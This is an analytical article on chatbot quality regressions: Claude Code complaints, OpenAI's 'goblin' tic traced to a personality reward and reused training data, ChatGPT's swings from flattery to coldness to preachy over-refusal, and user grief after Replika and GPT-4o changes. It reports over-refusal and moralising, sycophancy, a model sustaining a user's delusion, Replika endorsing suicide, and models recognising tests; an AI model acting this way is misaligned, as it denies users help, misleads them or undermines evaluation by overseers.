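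Running more evaluations makes it more likely that at least one will show a drop by chance. If an engineer runs 20 independent evaluations on a harmless change, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a "significant" result at the 5% level. Anthropic hasn't said how many evaluations it ran, how many attempts each included or how uncertain the 3% figure is. However, two models showed the drop on the same evaluation, which makes a fluke much less likely.

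Anthropic blamed the word limit only in combination with other prompt changes. To confirm that, engineers would have to test the prompt with the word limit alone, the other changes alone, both, and neither. Anthropic hasn't reported such a comparison, but it didn't need one to justify deleting the word limit.

Claude may still have been under instructions to be brief after the removal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the prompt after April 20 and wrote a script to counteract them. The script targeted five bad habits at once, and the only evidence that it helped is the user's impression, so InfoQ is too generous in treating the results as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The user's finding also doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because the company said it had removed the word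 limit, and the phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", is a different instruction.

Anthropic published a measurement for only one of the three causes, the word limit, which explains the least of what users had complained about. The limit was in force for four days in mid-April, more than a month after the complaints began.

### Trouble before the first listed change

Some evidence suggests that Claude Code had changed before March 4. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of her team's logs on GitHub. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Ben Vanik, 2026) presents the data, which cover 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made from January 30 to February 12, 2.8 from February 13 to March 7, and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files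 that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

Most of this fall came before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The weekly ratio dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, and none of the three listed changes can explain that drop.

The logs come from a single team, however, and Claude wrote the report from them. The team also went from running a few sessions at once in February to ten or more in March, which could have affected the later figures, though not the drop in mid-February. The work may also have changed, since programmers read a lot when they start on an unfamiliar part of a project and mostly edit when they are finishing it. The counts are probably accurate, but they don't establish what caused the change.

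Cherny initially offered two causes, the lower default effort and a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide on each turn how long to reason. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking on February 9, which fits Vanik's timing better than anything in the post-mortem. A user then sent Cherny the records of five bad sessions, all run at high effort, so the lower default could not have caused the problems in them. Cherny found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. The user did so and soon reported more poor results.

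The post-mortem published a few weeks later doesn't mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the clearing bug may have produced the same symptoms, or that Cherny's idea proved wrong on closer inspection. One problem with the first suggestion is that the bug removed earlier reasoning from the input, whereas Cherny described turns on which the model had produced none. Perhaps a model whose history contains little reasoning tends to reason less, but Anthropic hasn't said so. The second suggestion is quite possible, given what happened when the user switched adaptive thinking off.

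Some customers also doubted Anthropic's motives. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to save itself money and was using "latency" as an excuse. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, since processing fewer tokens is faster for the user and cheaper for both sides. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but ablations can't test a claim about intentions.

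### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's problem developed more slowly. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. It has not published the absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare after these increases.

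GPT-5.4 used the words much more, and by March 2026 people were discussing it publicly. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one user wrote that the model's quirks "irritate me like a tiny chaos goblin". Another suggested that such metaphors are efficient, because a word like "gremlin" conveys that something complicated is misbehaving for hidden reasons.

Mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses to users who had selected the Nerdy personality, whereas that explanation alone would have spread them fairly evenly across ChatGPT. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

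Selecting the Nerdy personality gave the model a system prompt describing a playful, wise mentor, with instructions such as "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." This might encourage whimsy in general, but it doesn't explain why the whimsy so often involved goblins, or why goblins became more common with each new model. OpenAI therefore looked at how it had trained the personality.

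During that training, a reward signal scored how well the model's answers suited the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI didn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with the creature answers ahead in 16. If the creature answers had an even chance of being ahead in each dataset, they would be ahead in 16 or more of the 21 about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even with the fewest possible datasets, provided that the datasets were reasonably independent.

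It is less clear whether the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. Engineers could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again. The reason for the high scores made little difference to the model's behaviour, because training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common.

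### How the habit left the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit had spread beyond that prompt, it measured how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.2 to 0.6 without it. Goblins would still be rare in answers without the prompt, but three times as common as before.

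This can happen because the same model parameters produce every answer, and the Nerdy prompt only adds text to the input. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after that text can easily make it somewhat more likely after other text too. Laboratory studies find similar spillover between traits, and *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) concludes that this spillover has a structure but is hard to predict.

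OpenAI also described how reused training data could amplify the habit and carry it into later models. If a playful answer calling a software bug "a little goblin" gets a high score, the model writes more such answers. OpenAI collects some of the model's answers as examples of good behaviour, and the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them, including the goblins. At this stage, the habit can spread without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Its search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

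GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy, the heaviest source of goblins, in mid-March, and they became less frequent in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. Nerdy's prompt can't have caused that increase because nobody was using it.

The comparison with and without the prompt is still weaker than an ablation. Other training was happening at the same time, and another reward might have encouraged mentions of creatures in both conditions. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the Nerdy reward. To measure how much the feedback loop contributed, it would need a third copy trained with the reward but without the reused answers. OpenAI hasn't reported any of these experiments and wrote, appropriately, that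 the evidence "suggests" a transfer.

### The instruction not to mention goblins

Once OpenAI knew the cause, it removed the reward and filtered answers with creature words out of its training data. Both measures help only models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, so OpenAI still needed a patch.

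The patch was a line in Codex's instructions, which Willison (2026) quoted on April 28. It told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other animals or creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that the line was in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub with Codex's code. Users found the line very funny. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, Nik Pash of the Codex team confirmed that the model's habit of mentioning goblins was one of the reasons for adding it. OpenAI published its investigation after the press had covered the instruction.

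The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* fairly calls the instruction a workaround, because it suppressed the words in one product and left the model unchanged. The chatbot-comparison site Arena, which published a chart of creature words in successive GPT models, is quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* as saying that it used no such instruction and could watch GPT-5.5 "run free". A commenter had asked the ordinary web version for a wry sense of humour and then told it that they liked the goblins. They said that goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn of that conversation.

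The same post describes an attempt to reproduce the habit, which mostly failed. Its author put short questions to five GPT models, usually ten times each. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and the three later models never did. The author took the results as evidence against OpenAI's explanation that training had caused the habit. But goblins had been appearing as metaphors in longer explanations, not in answers to questions about fantasy. Ten attempts are also very few. A word that appears in 1% of answers will be absent from all ten about 90% of the time.

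In the same test, GPT-5.5 was asked whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. This doesn't establish that the prompt's line about goblins caused the change, because the prompt contains many other instructions and the test compared only the full prompt with none. Anyone could test the line's effect with a command OpenAI published, which deletes that line and starts Codex with the rest of its instructions intact.

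### What outsiders can check

OpenAI published more figures than Anthropic, but Anthropic's tests were better at establishing causes. Anthropic's engineers removed a line and measured the difference. For the clearing bug, they found the error in the code that explains the symptoms. OpenAI's percentages are correlations. They fit its explanation well, and the persistence of goblins in GPT-5.5 strengthens the case, but the company never reported removing the suspected cause to see whether the habit would still develop.

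Outsiders can also verify more of Anthropic's account. Any customer can compare medium with high effort. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where a programmer can record the requests it sends, and Anthropic named the version (2.1.101) that fixed the clearing bug. Outsiders can't verify the 3% drop, because Anthropic didn't identify the evaluation or the number of attempts. In the goblin case, Arena's chart confirms that the words became more common in GPT models, but OpenAI is the only source for the claims about the reward and the reused training data.

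Anthropic's account implies that three changes explain the whole decline, which is its least secure claim. Vanik's logs end on April 1, so they can't be used to check whether Claude went back to reading as many files as it had in early February. Customer complaints would be easier to check. Anthropic fixed the clearing bug on April 10 and didn't add the word limit until April 16, so none of the three faults was active for nearly a week. If customers who had installed the corrected version complained much less that week than in March, the list of causes is probably close to complete. If they complained just as much, something is missing from it. Anthropic has those reports but hasn't published the count.

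## Comparing versions: ChatGPT from flattering to cold to preachy

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the training records. To follow ChatGPT's manner more generally, outsiders have to compare successive versions, using the company's announcements and its *system cards*, which report safety tests of new models. OpenAI changed the default model at least eleven times between August 2025 and October 2026, often in response to complaints about an earlier version. The evidence that one correction caused the next complaint is much better in some cases than in others.

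### Less flattery, and complaints of coldness

After the flattery of April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal, according to the GPT-5 system card. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These figures may overstate the improvement because OpenAI had trained the model on similar scores. A model can learn to leave out the compliments a grader penalizes and still agree with users too easily.

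GPT-5 became the default on August 7, 2025, and many users immediately found it cold. In a widely shared Reddit post, a user complained of short replies, less personality and tighter usage limits. On the same day, OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu and introduced a router, software that sends each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

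OpenAI soon repaired the router and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On August 15 it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. It said ChatGPT would use small touches such as "Good question", and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests.

The router fault can't explain complaints that continued after the repair. Much of the anger came from the removal of GPT-4o, which people had used daily, but OpenAI also accepted that GPT-5's tone needed changing. Length is harder to rule out, because a short answer can seem cold even if its wording is friendly. It would have helped to have people choose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 of about the same length. If they still preferred GPT-4o, neither brevity nor the loss of a familiar model could be the reason.

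### Caution, warmth and preaching

In its next correction, on October 3, OpenAI updated the default model to recognise signs of distress and guide people towards real-world support. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the answers that fell short of its aims by 65–80%.

That figure doesn't measure the effect on other users. On October 14, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He didn't blame a particular update. He promised a version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o.

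GPT-5.1 followed in November, and OpenAI described it as warmer by default. Users then complained that it was overfamiliar. The complaint closely matches the stated change, but OpenAI published no measure of warmth. Some of the overfamiliarity may have come from the reward for the Nerdy personality, since GPT-5.1 was also the model in which mentions of goblins first became noticeable.

In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Its everyday version, GPT-5.2 Instant, was supposed to build on the warm tone of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had also done more work on answers to people in distress. This time the complaints were about preaching. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI used the word "cringe" and acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, moralised before answering, and made unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions.

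In one of its published examples, the user asks "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant opened by telling the user that they were not broken, although they had not suggested that they were. That might comfort someone in despair, but a model trained to notice distress may sometimes respond to distress that isn't there. GPT-5.3 Instant left out that line, but its first sentence still reassured the user that the problem usually isn't that something is wrong with the person. It later added that dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people", such as thoughtful and emotionally deep ones. GPT-5.2 Instant had paid the user a similar compliment, so the new version seems to have dropped the counselling tone but kept some of the flattery.

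### What GPT-5.3 Instant gained and lost

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, promising fewer needless refusals, fewer disclaimers and fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." The company reported 26.8% fewer false statements on questions in areas such as medicine and law when the model could search the web, but gave no figures for refusals or tone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) measures the opposite risk, that a model will answer when it shouldn't. The table lists the categories that changed most. The last column shows how GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 compared when OpenAI retested them for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May.

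| Category (higher is better) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | May retest, 5.2 → 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 → 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 → 0.884 |
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 → 0.857 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.766 → 0.867 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.959 → 0.925 |
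| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.852 → 0.904 |

Each score is the share of answers that contained nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. Refusals and helpful answers within the rules both count as successes, so a model that refused every request would score 1.000. On sexual content in March, 7.4% of GPT-5.2's answers broke the policy, compared with 13.4% of GPT-5.3's.

Ordinary users would see far fewer violations than this. OpenAI's models had nearly reached the maximum score on its older tests, so the company built a harder one from real conversations in which existing models were not yet responding ideally. It also runs the test without ChatGPT's extra filters, including one meant to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users.

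Choosing prompts that older models handled badly puts those models at a disadvantage, because some of their failures will have been bad luck. A new model would do better on the same prompts even if it were no safer in general, so the gains in the table are more suspect than the drops. The biggest gain, on nonviolent illicit behaviour, did not recur in May, when GPT-5.1 scored 0.907 instead of 0.656 and GPT-5.3 scored slightly below GPT-5.2. OpenAI compares the latest version of each model and revises its prompts and graders, so it had changed the test, the models or both in the meantime.

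OpenAI acknowledged regressions on sexual content and, compared with GPT-5.2, on self-harm. It said that the drops in graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour had low statistical significance. The retest largely supports these judgements. Scores for sexual content and self-harm fell again, while the score for graphic violence rose. The score for violent illicit behaviour fell by about as much as before, so that drop may be real too. However, the two tests may share many prompts, so they can't be treated as independent.

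OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, but its May scores for extremism include 0.981 and 0.943, which together require at least 53. If there were exactly 53, GPT-5.3 made no mistakes and GPT-5.5 made three. OpenAI applied McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models differ. If the models were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to fail each of those three prompts. The same model would fail all three one time in four (2 × (1/2)³), so this drop of nearly six points is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is less safe.

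OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3 performed better than GPT-5.1 on average. This claim depends on how the company weighted the categories, because the unweighted average of the eight published scores is slightly lower for GPT-5.3 (0.905) than for GPT-5.1 (0.909).

OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tested GPT-5.3 on real users. This is reassuring, but such conversations are a small share of the total, so a limited trial could miss a modest increase. The company promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

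OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. It scored 4.4 points better than GPT-5.2 at asking for important missing information but 10.1 points worse at emergency triage, especially at judging when to ask for more context before referring someone to care. Perhaps the model had begun to ask more questions, which helps when a complaint is vague but wastes time in an emergency. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model asked too many questions or too few, and the web version of its system card describes the same drop without mentioning emergencies.

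### Moving along a trade-off, or improving it

A chatbot can be too cautious and refuse harmless requests, or not cautious enough and help with harmful ones. Correcting one fault often, though not necessarily, worsens the other.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant refused to help anyone hit a real target at long range, on the grounds that this could make a weapon more effective. It offered general physics or a simulation for a story instead. GPT-5.3 Instant replied with questions about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and calculated that an arrow shot at 300 feet per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance.

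Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gives every request a danger score from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.3. It gives the archery question 0.4. Another user wants to shoot at a neighbour's house and disguises the request as a sporting question, which gets 0.5. The model refuses both. Engineers can now do one of two things:

- They can raise the cutoff to 0.6. The model then helps the archer and also the person with the grudge, so it makes fewer needless refusals and gives more harmful answers. This is moving along the trade-off.
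- They can train the model to tell the two requests apart, so that the archery question drops to 0.1 and the disguised one stays at 0.5. With the cutoff still at 0.3, the model helps only the archer. This improves the trade-off.

The archery answers look the same in both cases. To know which happened, we would need two rates for each version: the share of harmless requests it refuses and the share of harmful requests it answers. OpenAI published only the second, which rose for sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI also says needless refusals became rarer, so this is the pattern we would expect from a move along the trade-off between the two rates.

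Other results don't fit a simple loosening. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations with a simulated user who adapts to the replies, the score for not encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot rose from 0.952 to 0.992 with GPT-5.3, although the self-harm score slipped from 0.920 to 0.911. GPT-5.2 also wasn't cautious about everything, since it scored well below GPT-5.1 on hate in both March and May. "Preachy" described GPT-5.2's manner and its treatment of some subjects, and a single cutoff is too simple to explain how it decided.

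### From GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5, 2026, and promised that the new model would be more concise and sound more natural. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) also mentions fewer gratuitous emoji. Paying users could keep the old model for three months, a gentler arrangement than in August 2025. In OpenAI's tests, the new model was significantly worse on sexual content and on graphic violence, a category now called "gore".

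OpenAI updated the model again later in May and on June 24. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the model that replaced it in August, compares all these versions on one test. The company warns that these scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards.

| Category (higher is better) | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Luna |
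|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| Self-harm, single answer | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, long conversation | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.911 |

The May update sharply reduced the faults that came with the launch version. Policy violations on sexual content fell from 16.4% of answers to 1.1%. Without a refusal rate, though, it's impossible to tell whether the model had become better at telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones or was just refusing more of them.

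The June update is the most useful for judging the supposed chain, because its stated purpose was to change the model's tone. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, reports that OpenAI wanted the model to be more conversational and better at understanding the goal behind a question. Both self-harm scores rose after the update, which suggests that a more relaxed manner doesn't always make a model less safe. However, the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 to 0.939. OpenAI may also have included separate safety training in the same update, in which case the tone change could have done some harm that the training outweighed.

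On August 6, free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan began to receive GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sol, OpenAI reported a statistically significant regression on self-harm in long conversations, from 0.967 to 0.901, but again saw no increase in undesirable answers among real users. The public complaint in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* was about swearing, which none of these tests measures.

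GPT-6 reached every ChatGPT tier in October (Moon, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, 2026). Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI published its safety results on October 7 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised them as fewer refusals and more talk in the title of its article, *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). On a set of health questions for clinicians, Luna's average answer grew 81%, from 2,920 characters to 5,289, only five months after OpenAI had advertised concision.

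The scores for self-harm, gore and sexual content fell again. The most striking drop was in a test of how the model treats users under 18. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna, so the share of answers that broke the stricter rules for teenagers rose from about 7% to 27%. These prompts are also deliberately difficult, and the rate in ordinary use must be much lower. But the drop is large, and OpenAI had spent the previous autumn trying to discourage this kind of attachment.

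GPT-6 resisted persistent attempts to trick it better than GPT-5.6 Sol had, so it wasn't less safe in every respect. 华尔街见闻 also reports OpenAI's warning that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The warning concerned a test of whether models obey access restrictions, but if the same happens in tests of conversation, comparisons of old and new versions will become less reliable. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, so the scores from earlier that month may no longer describe the version people use.

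### How far the chain holds

The best-supported link is between ChatGPT's caution in autumn 2025 and GPT-5.2's preachiness. Altman admitted that the caution had made ChatGPT worse for many people. GPT-5.2 then scored higher than GPT-5.1 on self-harm, and the score for mental health in long conversations rose from 0.832 to 1.000, but users complained that the model assumed emotions they didn't have. A model that errs on the side of seeing distress would produce both the higher scores and the complaints. OpenAI has not shown that the same training caused both, which would require an ablation.

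The next link, from making ChatGPT less preachy to weaker safety scores, is the best measured. OpenAI set out to reduce refusals, and in the same release its scores on sexual content and self-harm fell. The retest also showed a drop. But other changes in the release could be responsible. None of the complaints about GPT-5.3 that OpenAI has discussed concerned those subjects, so this was more a regression in OpenAI's tests than a public failure.

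The evidence for the earlier links is weaker. Training against flattery probably made GPT-5 seem colder, but users also lost older models, got shorter replies and faced a broken router on the same day, so the effect of the training is hard to isolate. The complaint about GPT-5.1 is consistent with too much warmth, but no measurement confirms this. Shorter answers don't explain the later complaints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 wrote health answers of almost the same length (2,101 and 2,140 characters), and GPT-5.2's answer about archery was annoying partly because it was so long.

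Nobody can check whether ChatGPT's original flattery returned, because OpenAI's system cards for its everyday models from March to August 2026 contain no sycophancy score. The closest measure is emotional reliance, but a chatbot can flatter users, for example by praising a bad business plan, without making them emotionally dependent on it.

Complaints could also alternate without one failure causing the next, if users want opposite things. A tone that annoys 1% of ChatGPT's users annoys millions of people, while those who like the current version have little reason to post about it. When OpenAI moves towards the people who complained, it moves away from others, who complain next. Altman reached a similar conclusion in August 2025, when he wrote that people needed to be able to customise the model's personality more. This explanation fits the swings between cold and overfamiliar better than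 it fits the refusals. OpenAI agreed that GPT-5.2 had refused questions it could have answered safely, which is a fault whatever tone a user prefers.

OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which should reduce complaints about its tone. But it can't let users choose how ChatGPT handles self-harm or emotional reliance, since someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may well choose the warmest version.

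## Studies of users after a chatbot's personality was changed

A correction can work as planned and still hurt people who relied on the old behaviour. Researchers have studied this mainly by comparing what users wrote online before and after a change. The first large case involved Replika, an app in which each user creates a companion to talk to, which can act as a friend, partner or spouse. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

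### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika's paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with their chatbot companions. The app had already drawn complaints, and the legal review *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* mentions several revisions to it in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

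*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how, after the Italian order, Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play without warning for all users, including adults outside Italy. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before February 1 restore their old companions.

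The update didn't settle the dispute with Italy either. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

### Measuring the reaction

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day afterwards, and positive posts rose from about 24 to 60.

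People were also posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts is a better measure than the number. The daily share rose by an average of 11 percentage points, while in the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point. After a later update that introduced a feature called Ask Replika, negativity fell by four points. These comparisons make it unlikely that users were reacting to the season or to updates in general.

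Users expressed other kinds of unhappiness besides grief. Posts mentioning mental health problems, with phrases such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, but posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in Replika, and in the other 40 they described losing their companion altogether.

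The team's newer study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each company's update. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika, and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The earlier Replika data also showed 38% of posts were negative after the update, but put the share before it at about 25%, so the size of the rise depends heavily on how researchers select and classify posts.

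The ChatGPT figure is also harder to interpret because the router fault and tighter usage limits gave people other reasons to complain that week. Posts describing the chatbot as "gone" or "someone else" are more specific evidence of loss. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of why an update can feel like losing someone. Users form an idea of a particular companion from how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves and what they have been through together. Some of these features matter much more than others, so a companion that keeps its name and memories may still seem like a stranger if it responds differently.

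An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues fits this theory. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn. An update that changed nothing scored 14, and one that improved the companion's command of language scored 21. A third update, which let the companion talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them, scored 40. Participants saw both new abilities as technical improvements, so they minded the third update for its effect on the relationship.

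### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it in August 2025, and retired it on February 13, 2026. Users campaigned against both removals under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with this hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, including 6% that did both. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the sudden loss of a creative partner a huge blow to their business.

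The posts came from only 381 accounts, and about two thirds of the posts expressed neither attachment nor dependence. Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights. Language about rights appeared in 52% of posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language, but the first group contained only 31 posts. Language about grief showed no similar pattern, so the result is better evidence of how people argued than of how distressed they were.

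Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 original posts from the #keep4o campaign, dated August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to code them because there were too many to code by hand. Besides asking for GPT-4o back, people questioned whether its successors were adequate replacements and how OpenAI had made its decisions. The posts continue for six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, but the study measures what people demanded and why, not whether they were still distressed.

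Nobody has established how many people GPT-4o's removal hurt. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) cites a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Far fewer felt an emotional bond with one, and the highest rate was under 10%, among those aged 25 to 34. The survey gives no figure for attachment to GPT-4o in particular.

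### Other companions, and how long the distress lasts

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions on which a company changed or shut down an AI companion, 15 of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of these, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so that they would not mistake events affecting everyone's mood for effects of the change.

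After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These changes are small in absolute terms. If the software had classified 2.0% of posts as suicidal before a disruption, it would classify about 2.2% afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is also uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The software relies on words and short phrases, so it might mistake a post saying that a company had "killed" a companion for one about suicide.

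The increase in stress faded at a rate that would have erased it in about 15 days, just after the data end. De Freitas and colleagues found that negativity about Replika stayed above its old level on all but one day until their data end, 26 days after the update, so it may have lasted longer.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of AI companions. Some users gradually recovered, while others described persistent grief. Reports of anxiety and depression came largely from users' own accounts, not clinical diagnoses. There is good evidence that distress lasted for weeks, but hardly any on how people were doing months later.

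### Whether the distress counts as a failure

Of these changes, Replika's has the strongest argument for being called a failure. The regulator was worried about children, but Luka removed erotic role-play for adults worldwide without telling them. The update would have passed a test of whether companions had stopped taking part in erotic role-play. Luka later restored the old companions for existing users, which showed that it could have spared many of them the loss.

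Training GPT-5 to flatter less was a fix, but removing GPT-4o was less clearly one. It was a separate decision, which Do and colleagues class as ordinary product development. OpenAI then offered both models to subscribers for six months. Users' grief over GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to reduce flattery.

Others would accept the distress because the old behaviour could do worse harm. GPT-4o had kept Allan Brooks in a delusion for three weeks. Scientific American describes a user who asked Replika whether it would be good if they killed themselves, and it replied "it would, yes". Preventing a few such cases could justify weeks of unhappiness for many other people, and the people a fix protects will seldom know it or post about it. This is a good argument for correcting dangerous behaviour, but a weaker one for removing erotic role-play for adults, and it doesn't justify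 making changes without warning when the danger isn't urgent.

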